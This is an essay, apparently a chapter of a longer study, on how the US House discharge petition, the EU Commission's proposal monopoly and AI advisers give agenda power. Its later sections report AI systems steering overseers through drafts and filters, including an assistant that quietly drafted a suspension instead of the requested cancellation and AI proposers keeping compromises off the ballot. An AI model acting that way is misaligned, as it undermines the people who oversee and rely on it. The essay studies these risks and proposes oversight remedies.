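*The Discharge Rule in the House* (Beth 2015) describes the discharge petition as the only way for a House majority to get a vote on a bill when the committee holding it, the majority party's leaders and the Rules Committee all oppose a vote.

Most other routes to the floor need help from the Speaker, the Rules Committee or the committee that has the bill. The Speaker decides whom to recognise for a motion to suspend the rules, and normally recognises the chair of the committee that has the bill. The Rules Committee can pull a bill out of another committee by writing a special rule for it, but nobody can make it do so. A few narrow kinds of measure, such as some resolutions of disapproval under "fast track" laws, can reach the floor without their help.

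For ordinary bills, then, a gatekeeper's power depends on what a discharge petition costs the members who use it.

### The steps

Members can aim a petition at the bill itself or at a special rule for debating it. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) notes that the second method has become more common. It works like this:

1. A member writes and introduces a special rule for the bill. The rule must spend seven legislative days in the Rules Committee, and the bill must have spent 30 in its own committee unless that committee has already reported it. (A legislative day is usually a day on which the House meets.)
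2. The member files the petition with the Clerk. Others can sign it only in the chamber, while the House is in session. The Clerk publishes the names daily, and members may withdraw theirs until the petition is complete.
3. At 218 signatures, the list closes and the motion waits on a calendar for another seven legislative days.
4. Any signer may then announce that she will offer the motion, and the Speaker must schedule it within two legislative days.
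5. The House debates the motion for 20 minutes and votes. If the motion passes, members debate and vote on the special rule, and then take up the bill.

The votes in the last step need only a majority of those voting, but the petition needs 218 signatures even when seats are vacant or members are ill, so an absent supporter counts the same as an opponent. Members also cannot offer the motion in the last six days of a session.

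A committee can defeat a petition aimed at the bill itself by reporting the bill and then leaving it on the calendar. A petition for a special rule avoids this. If it succeeds, its supporters also decide how long the House will debate the bill and which amendments it will allow, a power the Rules Committee normally holds.

Leaders can use the second seven-day wait to regain that power. The Rules Committee may report its own special rule for the same bill, or for an alternative, with a clause that disposes of the petition's motion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2019) explains. The petitioners can try to defeat this rule on the floor. If they lose, the House votes on the subject, but on the leaders' terms.

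### Ninety years of petitions

Supporters of the original discharge procedure expected members to use it mainly as a threat. Jackman (2013), in *Letting Majorities Rule*, quotes Champ Clark, a future Speaker, who predicted in 1910 that the House would seldom need the procedure because members would hold it "in terrorem" over the committees. The first version required no petition, and one member offered 107 discharge motions to waste time. The majority made the procedure nearly useless in 1912. Progressive Republicans revived it in 1924 with a petition requirement, and the House changed the number of signatures required several times, to as few as 145 in 1931, before returning to 218 in 1935.

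The Congressional Research Service's *The Discharge Rule in the House* gives the record from 1931 to the early 2000s.

| Stage | Petitions | Share of those filed |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 563 | 100% |
| Got the required signatures | 47 | 8.3% |
| House voted to discharge | 26 | 4.6% |
| House passed the measure | 19 | 3.4% |
| Became law | 2 | 0.4% |

The two laws were the first federal minimum wage, in 1938, and a federal pay bill in 1960. But these figures leave out bills that leaders or committees released after somebody filed a petition. Wolfensberger reports in The Hill that the House considered another 42 of the 563 by other means. Beth counted 30 measures that by 2015 had become law or received some other final approval after a discharge attempt. Most had reached the floor by another route. Some would probably have come up anyway, so 30 is closer to an upper limit on the procedure's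 successes than a count of them.

For example, after a petition for a special rule on the 2002 campaign finance law reached 218 signatures, the Rules Committee reported its own version of the rule, and the House used that version. In 2015, by contrast, supporters of the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, completed the petition process. They collected all 218 signatures in one day, and the House passed their bill 313 to 118. The bill didn't become law, but Congress put its text into another one that did.

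In 2018 a discharge petition for an immigration bill stopped at 216 signatures, two short of the number required. The Rules Committee then wrote its own rule for the bill, and the House adopted the rule but defeated the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2023). The petitioners had forced a vote even though their petition fell short.

### The petitions of 2025 and 2026

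From 1995 to the end of 2022, only the discharge petitions of 2002 and 2015 reached 218 signatures. Two more reached that number in the Congress of 2023–24, one for tax relief after disasters and one for the Social Security benefits of some public-sector retirees. The House then passed both bills under suspension of the rules, and both became law.

In the next Congress the procedure became almost routine. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) counted eight completed petitions by May 20, 2026, already a record for the procedure in its modern form. Two more in the autumn brought the total to ten, though in November WOKV's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026) still gave it as eight, which looks out of date. The table shows nine of the ten.

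| Subject | Reached 218 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy voting for new parents | 2025 | House chose another arrangement |
| Bargaining rights of federal workers | November 2025 | Passed the House |
| Epstein files | November 2025 | Passed 427–1 and became law |
| Health-insurance subsidies | December 17, 2025 | Passed the House |
| Protected status for Haitian migrants | By May 2026 | Passed the House |
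| Aid to Ukraine and sanctions on Russia | By May 2026 | Passed the House |
| Faster first union contracts | May 20, 2026 | Passed the House |
| Veterans' benefits | September 15, 2026 | House vote planned for November 12 |
| Second Epstein files bill | November 11, 2026 | Passed 419–4, went to the Senate |

The Washington Examiner reported that by mid-June, six of the first eight had led to a bill that passed the House, but only the first Epstein bill had become law.

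Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, opened that first petition on September 2, 2025, to make the Justice Department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Hours later, a House committee released 33,000 files of its own. The Washington Examiner's *House GOP leadership fights back against discharge petitions* quotes a White House official who warned Republicans that helping Massie would be "a very hostile act to the administration". Marjorie Taylor Greene, Lauren Boebert and Nancy Mace signed anyway. Once the petition had enough signatures, Trump dropped his opposition. House leaders put the text into a separate bill and brought it up under suspension of the rules. The House passed it on November 18, eleven weeks after Massie filed the petition.

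Johnson had more success against Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican who wanted to let members with newborn children vote by proxy. Her petition reached 218 signatures, but the House voted to set it aside in favour of vote pairing.

Jared Golden, a Democrat, filed a petition in June 2025 to force a vote on restoring federal workers' bargaining rights. He did not complete it until November, when five centrist Republicans had joined him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Forced House Votes Take Off as Rank-and-File Flex Their Power* (2025). The petition on health-insurance subsidies was much faster. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, filed it on November 12, according to the Clerk of the House, and it was complete 35 days later. That was still too late to stop the subsidies from expiring at the end of December, while the motion waited on the calendar. By the time the House passed the bill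 in the new year, supporters had to revive the benefit instead of continuing it.

Donald Norcross, another Democrat, took a month to complete his petition on union contracts in the spring of 2026. All but seven of the 218 signers were Democrats. According to LegiList, the House voted 221 to 201 on June 9 to adopt a special rule from the discharge calendar, almost certainly Norcross's. Representative Rob Bresnahan said that 28 Republicans voted for the final bill. At least 21 of them were therefore willing to vote for the bill but not to sign the petition.

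The discharge petition for the veterans' bill needed one more Republican signature in September, and Mace provided the last one, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026). The bill appears to be the Major Richard Star Act, on disability pay, which Newsroom America listed for a vote on November 12.

Massie's second Epstein petition shows how the House calendar can delay a petition. *Massie's Epstein Files Showdown*, a newsletter post by sayerji, records that he filed it on August 31, 2026 and had 216 names by September 16. The next day Speaker Johnson sent the House home for seven weeks, during which nobody could sign. Two Democrats who had been ill promised to sign on their return, and the petition reached 218 names on November 11. Johnson accused Massie of trying to "cause chaos on the way out" but brought the bill up under suspension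 himself, according to CBS News' *House to vote on compelling Justice Department to release more Epstein files*. The bill passed on December 1 with 208 Republican votes, though only four Republicans had signed the petition. The next day, IBTimes UK's *Epstein Files Bill Passes 419-4 as Four Republicans Explain Their Opposition* reported that supporters in the Senate planned to ask for unanimous consent, which a single senator could refuse.

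### Who signs, and what it costs them

None of those four Republicans was returning to Congress. Massie had lost his primary to a challenger backed by Trump, and Mace had run for governor. This fits the idea that members who no longer need their party's help risk less by defying its leaders. Of the four who signed the first Epstein petition, only Boebert will still be in the House in January, but that doesn't show that signing ended anyone's career. Mace's defeat in the governor's race, for instance, may have had nothing to do with it.

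Members in close races are the other regular signers, because a popular bill may help them more at home than their leaders can hurt them. Leaders have tried to discourage signing. Virginia Foxx, who chairs the Rules Committee, called petitions "terrible" and said nobody in the majority should ever sign one. According to exiledpolicy's *The Discharge Petition Process Is a Way to Break the Legislative Logjam*, she also wanted to get back campaign contributions from Republicans in the party's programme for its most endangered members, several of whom had signed petitions.

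Leaders can apply such pressure more easily because they can see who has signed. Signers' names stayed secret until 1993, when Representative James Inhofe used a discharge petition to end the secrecy, as Leader's Edge (2026) recounts. He got his signatures after threatening to reveal who hadn't signed, and The Wall Street Journal published the list. Publicity can also encourage members to sign, since voters can see who has refused to sign a petition for a bill they like. Jackman suspects that on balance it made majority members more reluctant to sign.

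The narrow Republican majority also made petitions easier to complete. No Labels, an advocacy group, calculates in *Why discharge petitions are gaining traction in today's House* that a united Democratic Party needed four Republicans in late 2025, compared with 24 at the start of Trump's first term. Massie told NOTUS that the margin mattered more than Johnson's leadership. The margin can't be the whole explanation, because Democrats began 2021 with just 222 seats and no petition reached 218 signatures in that Congress. The minority also has to stay united, and a few majority members have to want the bill enough to sign.

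Leaders responded by talking about changing the rule. Steve Scalise, the Republican floor leader, said he would like a higher threshold for many such motions. Axios reported that Johnson had also floated changes, but Johnson said he had been misquoted and that a higher threshold "hasn't even been part of the discussion", according to The Washington Times (2025). The threshold was still 218 signatures when the second Epstein petition succeeded in November 2026. The House last changed the timetable in 2019, when it stopped limiting discharge motions to two Mondays a month.

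Raising the signature threshold for petitions would require a majority vote. In November 2025, when the House had 219 Republicans and 213 Democrats, three Republicans could have defeated the change by joining a united minority, because a tied vote fails. A majority party may therefore be unable to make petitions harder if some of its members are willing to sign them. Democrats, who supplied most of the signatures, will have the majority when the next House adopts its rules in January 2027.

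### A strong gate or a working threat

For most of its history, few members used the discharge petition. One explanation is that signing is too risky for them, so leaders can block what they like. Jackman accepts that the risks are high, since signers break the custom that committees defer to one another and may lose their party's favours, but she argues that the petition can also work without anyone using it. A public fight over a petition hurts the leaders as well, so if they believe that 218 members will sign, they do better to release the bill first.

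The two explanations can both be true of the same House. In the earlier example, the floor median is at 0, the majority party's median is at 30, and leaders want to block every bill whose fallback is between 0 and 60. Members of the minority can sign a petition freely, but it also needs the signature of the floor median, who belongs to the majority. If signing is as bad for her as a policy 25 away from her ideal, she would sign when the fallback is 40, so leaders who know this bring up the bill themselves. She wouldn't sign when the fallback is 20, so leaders block the bill. There is no petition in either case. There would also be no petitions if signing did her no harm, because leaders couldn't block anything, or if signing were as bad for her as a policy 60 or more away, because she would never sign.

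In this example, a petition reaches 218 only if leaders misjudge how much members stand to lose by signing. Real leaders may also prefer to be forced into a vote. A Speaker who loses to a petition can tell most of his party that he resisted, and he gives up little if he expects the Senate or the President to stop the bill. That may be why Johnson let so many petitions go ahead. If so, the petitions of 2025–26 show that a determined majority can get a vote, but also that leaders don't always give in beforehand, even when they expect a petition to succeed.

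The best-known case of a successful threat is the civil rights bill of 1963. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, filed a petition to get it out of the Rules Committee and was 50 signatures short at Christmas. Members went home, found strong support for the bill, and began to sign when they came back. The Rules Committee released the bill before the petition was complete. We can't tell from a few famous cases how often this happens, because a leader who gives way before anyone files a petition leaves no record of it.

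Jackman compared American state legislative chambers whose committees could block bills. In 1999–2000, the majority party's roll rate was about two percentage points higher in chambers where the floor had a discharge procedure. In a chamber that takes 1,600 votes, that would mean 32 more rolls. Clerks told her that members hardly ever used the procedure, so if it caused the difference, it did so mostly as a threat. But only eight of the chambers with gatekeeping committees lacked a discharge procedure, so the comparison group is small, and those eight may have differed from the rest in other ways.

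The details of the procedure also seemed to matter. Roll rates were nearly 7 percent where members could try to discharge a bill at once and 4.6 percent where they had to wait. They were 1.8 points lower where discharge needed a written petition instead of a motion on the floor. The US House requires a petition, publishes the signers' names and makes supporters wait, so Jackman thought the threat of discharge was weaker there than in most states. In 2013 she didn't expect it to force a vote on the Senate's immigration bill, which Speaker John Boehner was holding back because most House Republicans opposed it.

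Tracking many bills while members collect signatures would give better evidence. If the threat works, leaders should release or renegotiate bills more often as petitions approach 218 signatures, and more often than they do for similar bills without petitions. If leaders hold out until the end, or bring up only versions designed to lose, their gatekeeping power is stronger. Rule changes offer another test. Publishing signatures in the 1990s should have changed which bills leaders released, even in years when no petition succeeded, but Jackman knew of no systematic study of the effect.

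Researchers could also ask members privately which blocked bills they would vote for, and compare the answers with the petition signatures. Recorded votes on forced bills are a poor substitute because members may not vote in public the way they would in private. Most of the 204 or more Republicans who voted for the second Epstein bill without signing the petition may have wanted it all along, or they may have disliked it and been unwilling to vote no in public. The votes of the 21 or more who did the same on union contracts are better evidence of support, because most of their party voted against the bill and they could easily have done so too.

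### The European Commission

In the European Union, a majority can't bring its own text to a vote in this way. Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union requires nearly all legislation to start with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The few exceptions include police cooperation, where a quarter of the member states may propose a law.

Under Articles 225 and 241 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Parliament can request a proposal from the Commission by a majority of all its members, and the Council of national ministers can do so by a simple majority. The Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons. A million citizens can make a similar request through the European citizens' initiative.

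Once the Commission has made a proposal, Parliament and the Council can each reject or amend it. The Council can usually adopt a proposal by qualified majority, but under Article 293 it normally needs unanimity to amend one against the Commission's wishes. A qualified majority takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Suppose the outcome will be 30 if nothing passes, the Commission proposes 65, and every government but one wants 50. Those governments prefer 65 to 30, and if the remaining government likes 65, it can stop them from changing the proposal to 50. The unanimity requirement no longer applies if the proposal reaches conciliation, the final round of bargaining between Parliament and the Council, where the Council can accept a compromise by qualified majority.

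Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission, but that takes two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, and it is a drastic response to one missing proposal. It is more practical for Parliament or the Council to threaten to hold up something else the Commission wants. This can help them bargain for a proposal, but the Commission still writes the text.

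## Whether the results carry over to an AI adviser to an oversight board

A treaty gives the European Commission its control of the agenda. An AI adviser, a system that drafts, filters, ranks or summarises what a board considers, has no vote and no formal right to propose or block anything, but boards have begun to use such systems for work that affects what they vote on.

### What boards use AI for

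*AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) surveyed 777 Norwegian board members in early 2026. Among those who used AI in their board work, 40 percent used it to read ahead or summarise papers, and 32 percent used it to prepare agendas. Only 13 percent of respondents were comfortable with AI as a decision-maker. Some boards that would not give an AI system a vote may therefore let one help decide what they vote on. Lang and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound because the respondents chose to take part and more than half used AI every day.

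Other estimates vary widely. *AI In The Boardroom*, an article by the law firm Fasken, cites a Nasdaq survey from May 2026 in which 10 percent of respondents said they used AI for board work. According to the same survey, "by some accounts" about two-thirds of board members did.

Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) reports a survey of company secretaries, in-house lawyers and similar staff. Among those at public companies, 71 percent were unsure whether directors had used AI for meetings in the previous six months, and only 8 percent said their company expected directors to check AI output. Some comments suggested that management or governance staff, rather than directors, used AI to prepare the board's papers. Directors who receive such papers have an AI adviser they didn't choose and may not know about.

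According to Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, AI advisers appeal to managers mainly because they can sort incoming cases so that managers look only at the important ones, suggest options, condense long documents, and answer questions about trade-offs. Sorting cases resembles gatekeeping, and suggesting options resembles proposing. Condensing documents affects what voters know about the options, which matters in the models where only the agenda setter knows what a proposal or the fallback would bring.

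### AI systems that draft what people vote on

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to find common ground in small groups, comes closer to the setter's role. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
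2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winner or a few of the top drafts.
4. Participants rank what they see and write critiques of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, selects from them in the same way, and the group ranks those too.
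5. Participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The group makes the final choice, but participants can't put their own text to a vote and never see most of the drafts. This is close to a proposal monopoly, though unlike a school board, the system selects drafts by predicting what the participants want. If its predictions are right, it acts like an agenda setter who shares the group's preferences.

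The experiments suggest that the system's statements were often good, since participants endorsed them more than those of human mediators. Tessler and colleagues report that the simulated election contributed most to this result. Revising the statements after critiques increased approval further. But the revised statements also gave minority views more weight than their share of the group, whereas the first-round statements had weighted them in proportion. The researchers found this by analysing many groups, and a participant who read one finished statement would have had little chance of noticing it.

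Critics object to what the system is designed to find. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that deliberation shouldn't aim for consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the system's target, its training data and its way of adding up opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation" because participants never talk to one another. These are partly complaints about the agenda, since a draft that clearly explained why the group disagreed might do badly in the simulated election, and the group would then never see it.

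*Generative social choice* aims to produce a representative set of statements instead of a single winner. Fish, Gölz and Parkes (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, used this method to reduce survey answers on abortion policy to five statements. Of 100 US residents, 84 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by the set. The researchers prove that the set is representative if the language model answers certain questions correctly, and they test how well a real model answers them.

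Such a guarantee limits what a filter can leave out, but it doesn't ensure that the ballot includes the best compromise. Suppose four members of a board want 10, one wants 50 and four want 90. The two options that match the most members are 10 and 90, which are the first choices of eight of the nine. That ballot leaves out 50, which would beat either option by five votes to four.

### How often people accept what an AI system gives them

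Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, ran an experiment with 360 people. In one case, users wanted a letter of cancellation, but an AI assistant drafted one that only suspended the arrangement. Of 60 people, 45 sent the assistant's letter and seven sent one that carried out the original instruction.

Eleven of the 45 still said at the end that they intended to cancel, so the letter they sent did not do what they wanted. The others may have come to prefer suspension, which is also a form of influence but less clearly a mistake. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people sent anything, but the letters they sent were faithful to it. This suggests that people deal better with an objection they can see than with a draft that quietly departs from what they wanted. However, these people acted alone, and a board has several readers who might catch the change.

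Summaries can also move opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search results. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its position, in both their attitudes and the policies they supported, than those who saw none. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier work that found AI summaries of scientific studies often leave out the limits of the findings.

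Accepting a draft or a summary without checking it can be a reasonable choice. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) cites research suggesting that people weigh the effort of checking an AI system's output against the ease of accepting it, and that they rely too much on the output even when it comes with an explanation.

None of this work tests agenda power itself. No study has come to light that measures whether an AI system can move a human board away from what it wants by choosing what it votes on. The nearest is an experiment by Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, where AI models played every part. (This is a different Ali from the one who studied setters with several rounds.)

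In the main version, the language model Qwen3-Next-80B represented each of three groups and was instructed to get the best payoff for that group. One representative asked for a plan, another chose the only plan to go to a vote, and all three voted. If any representative voted no, every group got its fallback. The table shows the payoffs in one game.

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
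|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another possible plan | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

In the setter model, the proposer offers the plan that gives it 57, the most it can get past the other two. This proposer instead offered the plan that would have given it 77. The requesting representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback.

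In all 60 games, the requesting representative asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups. The proposer offered such a plan six times when it was reminded only that it needed three yes votes. Choosing among the four plans at random would have produced one about 30 times. When Fuad Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered such a plan 31 times.

The AI proposers kept good compromises off the ballot but seldom profited from doing so. They made the offer that the setter model predicts in two of the 60 games without the counts and in 14 with them. A more capable model might count votes better and so make more use of the monopoly. The voters also had an easy task, because they saw exactly what their group would gain or lose, which human board members rarely do, and they rejected every offer that would have lost it points.

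### Formal rights and practical power

If agenda power comes only from rules, an adviser without rights has none. Any board member may propose something else, ask to see what the adviser left out, or move to stop using the adviser. Sceptics make the same argument about congressional committees, but it is stronger here because the board can drop an adviser without breaking up a party or rewriting a chamber's rules.

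AI may even weaken the people who already filter a board's information. Corrs' *Information oversight and modern duty of care* points out that management selects and interprets information before directors see it. Mondaq's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* argues that a director who can query the underlying records with an AI tool depends less on how management presents them.

The opposing view draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. Park applies this to AI and concludes that a system that proposes the options "can acquire real authority even if managers retain formal sign-off". *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the same point about whoever controls which hypotheses or alternatives researchers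 see.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that an AI system may settle what a decision is about before anyone drafts an option, by turning need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. According to *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a committee may see only the last summary when several systems and analysts each handle part of the work.

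These are arguments rather than measurements, but an Australian court case shows that people without a formal veto can keep a matter from a board. In March 2026, the Federal Court found that two former executives of the casino company Star Entertainment had breached their duties in handling the risks of money laundering and other crime. It dismissed the case against seven former non-executive directors, as ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* records. (ASIC, the Australian companies regulator, brought the case.)

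Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* explains that the directors were entitled to rely on the chief executive and the general counsel to bring serious risks to them, and neither did. Some of the information was in the board's papers, but sometimes only in an appendix or in understated form. According to AICD's *AI and board reporting*, Justice Lee said that directors cope with such papers by reading what looks central, skimming the rest, and assuming that "anything truly alarming would have been highlighted".

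An AI adviser that decides what to highlight would have the same kind of influence as an executive who does so. But executives have duties and a standing that directors rely on. An AI system has neither, so directors may find it harder to defend relying on one. Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*, read the judgment to mean that AI can help directors with their papers but can't take over their personal duty to judge for themselves. The judge also rejected the argument that there was too much to read, because a board can and must control the information it receives.

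The law assumes that a board can look beyond what its adviser presents, but the practice he described suggests that boards often don't. The two views differ mainly on how hard this is.

### A board at 50 and an adviser at 30

The setter model can make this more precise, though this example is an inference from the model and not a finding about real boards. Suppose an oversight board is deciding how tightly to restrict a new product, on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 100 (stop everything). The board's median member wants 50, and the adviser wants 30.

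| Fallback | Board votes only on the adviser's draft | Adviser decides only whether the subject comes up | Members amend and add items freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 or 50 (a tie) | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

In the second column, the adviser is in a setter's position. A draft of 30 passes if the fallback is 10 or 100, but the board accepts nothing below 40 if the fallback is 40 or 60.

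A strict default protects the board from a bad draft only if the default is close to what the board wants. If everything stops unless the board acts, the fallback is 100, and this lenient adviser gets exactly the outcome it favours, because the median member would rather have 30 than a complete stop. The threat of closing the schools works the same way. The direction of the adviser's bias doesn't matter, since an adviser at 70 would get 70 from a fallback of either 0 or 100.

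The strict default does prevent anything dangerous from going ahead when the board runs out of time or can't agree. A board that worries more about failing to decide than about what its adviser drafts may reasonably keep that default and look for other protection against the adviser.

The last column assumes that members can produce their own option without effort. Suppose instead that finding and drafting one is as bad for the median member as being 15 points from her ideal. She will then accept any draft within 15 points of 50 and replace anything further away, so with a fallback of 100 the adviser can get 35. If c is this cost and d is the distance between the fallback and 50, then

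outcome = 50 − (the smallest of 20, d and c).

The 20 is the distance between the adviser's ideal and the board's.

| Cost of drafting an alternative | Outcome if the fallback is 100 | Outcome if the fallback is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 |
| 15 | 35 | 40 |
| 20 or more | 30 | 40 |

The adviser has no power in the first row and a setter's power in the last. Nobody appears to have measured where real boards fall between them. The Star directors said that their papers ran to hundreds of pages and that some critical ones arrived minutes before a meeting, which suggests that their board would have found it hard to produce its own alternatives. A board whose members can get a second draft from another AI system in seconds may find it easy. However, a member has to suspect that something is missing before she looks for it, so a fast drafting tool won't help if the adviser's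 options all look reasonable.

The example also has only one issue and one vote. An adviser that could keep submitting new drafts on several issues at once might move the outcome further, at least if the board always followed its drafts.

### A skewed filter without any aims

An adviser with no preferences could produce the same result in this example. Suppose an AI system ranks drafts by how closely they resemble the board's past decisions, and the board's median member used to want 30. The system proposes 30 whatever the fallback is. If the fallback is 10 or 100, the board accepts, just as it would if the adviser were trying to get 30.

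An adviser with aims and a skewed filter produce different results only when the fallback is good. With a fallback of 60, the adviser would draft 40 and the board would pass it, while the filter would still offer 30 and the board would vote it down. A board is therefore most likely to notice a skewed filter when the fallback is good, which is also when it depends least on the filter.

Yang found that some models kept an outdated understanding of a user after the user had changed direction, and some of these changed the text they produced to fit it. The company that sells the system can also skew its advice. Park tested models on 20 choices between two options, and compared one open model before and after *alignment*, the training that companies use to make a model safe, honest and harmless. After this training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave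 it good reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. When Park had models rank the interests of different groups, alignment changed whose interests came first but did not make the ranking neutral.

He also calculates how far a system would have to move to reverse its recommendation, using a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. A system that normally recommends one option 90 percent of the time has to move about 0.51 to reach an even split. One that recommends it 99 percent of the time has to move about 1.61, roughly three times as far. Rewording the question won't reverse the recommendation if training keeps the system from moving that far.

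This evidence is weaker for commercial systems than for the open model, because nobody outside the companies that make them can compare them before and after training. It still gives a board reason to doubt that asking the same adviser for another option will produce a real alternative.

### What approval rates leave out

A board might approve every draft its adviser puts forward in a year because the adviser understands what the board wants. It might also approve them only because each was better than the fallback. For example, a board that prefers 50 would accept a proposal of 30 if the fallback were 100, because 30 is closer to 50.

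The vote margins may not help much either. Suppose the board has nine members who want 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. If the fallback is 100, a draft of 50 passes by seven votes to two, and a draft of 30 passes by six to three. The board could tell the two advisers apart only if it knew what its members wanted, just as we can't tell from a low roll rate whether a majority party has strong gatekeeping power or nothing to block.

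In one case in Fuad Ali's experiments, more approvals meant worse results for some voters. When the groups' interests conflicted, another model, GPT-4.1, passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity it passed only two, and both benefited everyone.

His main experiment shows that a record of requests would be more useful than a voting record. In the game with the fallback of 42, the voting record shows only that the requesting representative blocked a deal, while the record of requests shows that it had asked for a better one. A board could keep a list of what its members asked for and compare it with what reached a vote.

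A filter that suits the board is worth keeping. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), people made better decisions when an AI system shortened their list of possible actions. The list can range from every possible action to only the system's first choice, which would leave the person nothing to decide. A board can also gain from an adviser's greater knowledge, just as a chamber may gain from an expert committee's. Any remedy should aim to keep this benefit while making it easier to see what the adviser leaves out.

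### Remedies for boards

No one has tested the following remedies on a human board with an AI adviser, so the case for them rests on analogy with legislatures and on experiments in other settings.

All of them require the board to know that it has an adviser. Sharry and colleagues recommend that management disclose whether and how it used AI to prepare papers, and that directors disclose how they used it to read them. Mondaq advises boards to treat AI tools as part of their own reporting system, subject to approval, controls and regular reviews. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Governance* (December 2026) reports that the UK's Chartered Governance Institute has called for human oversight of AI output in new guidance. But someone who checks only the output will miss whatever the system left out.

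A board can check a random sample of the items its adviser discards. Suppose the adviser discards 900 alerts, and the board would have wanted to see 18 of them. A sample of 50 has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of the 18, and a sample of 150 has about a 96 percent chance. Someone other than the adviser should draw the sample, and the members who read it should judge each item before they see the adviser's assessment of it. They should also note whether the mistakes favor one side. If nearly all the missed alerts would have led to tighter restrictions, the filter is probably skewed, even if it makes few mistakes overall.

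Sampling the discarded items works for a gatekeeper but not for a proposer, because those items don't include options that nobody drafted. A second source of proposals can help. If the first adviser drafts 30 and the second drafts 60, the median member chooses 60, and further offers would bring both drafts closer to 50. Park cites Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole's argument that rival advocates each present a selective case, but competition between them keeps this in check. However, two systems with the same training might both draft 30, and the board would then gain nothing from the second.

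Some experimental evidence suggests that an AI system can help a group by challenging it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the group could find the right one only by pooling what each member alone knew. In some groups, an AI system summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

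| Help from AI | Groups that chose the right candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| Private messages to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

The difference is large, but we can't tell how much of it came from arguing for an alternative, because the system also did the other two things. It didn't choose the candidates and wasn't told which one was right. The groups with AI help were also much more likely to vote unanimously. That was useful here, but if the system had favored one candidate, the same readiness to agree might have helped the wrong one. This is a reason to keep the system that runs the discussion separate from the one that drafts the options.

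Members could also have the right to put their own items to a vote. In Fuad Ali's main experiment, a rule that always included the requested plan on the ballot would have given members a vote on a plan that benefited everyone in all 60 games, instead of six or 31, though he didn't test this rule. Such a right helps only if members know what to ask for. In his earlier games with GPT-4.1, the other representatives never suggested the compromise in 24 attempts under unanimity, so the right would have achieved little there.

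The right must also be easier to use than a discharge petition. A board of nine could let any one member add an item, perhaps with a limit of one per meeting so that the additions don't use up the time the adviser is meant to save. The member should be able to have someone other than the adviser draft the item, because otherwise the adviser would still be writing the text.

Finally, the board can choose its fallback. For recurring decisions, it could vote in advance, when nothing is urgent, on what applies if it doesn't act. The fallback might be to continue under the present restrictions instead of stopping everything. In the example, a fallback of 60 keeps the outcome within 10 points of what the median member wants, even if nobody can draft an alternative.

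A fallback that repeats the last decision is less reliable. Like Oregon's safety net for school budgets, it would let the adviser keep whatever it got last time. For new kinds of decision, the board may not know in advance what it would want, and no fallback will be reliably close to it. The board then depends more on the other remedies, which make it easier to notice and draft an alternative. In the formula only the smallest number counts, so a board can get close to 50 if either its fallback is good or alternatives are easy enough to notice and draft.
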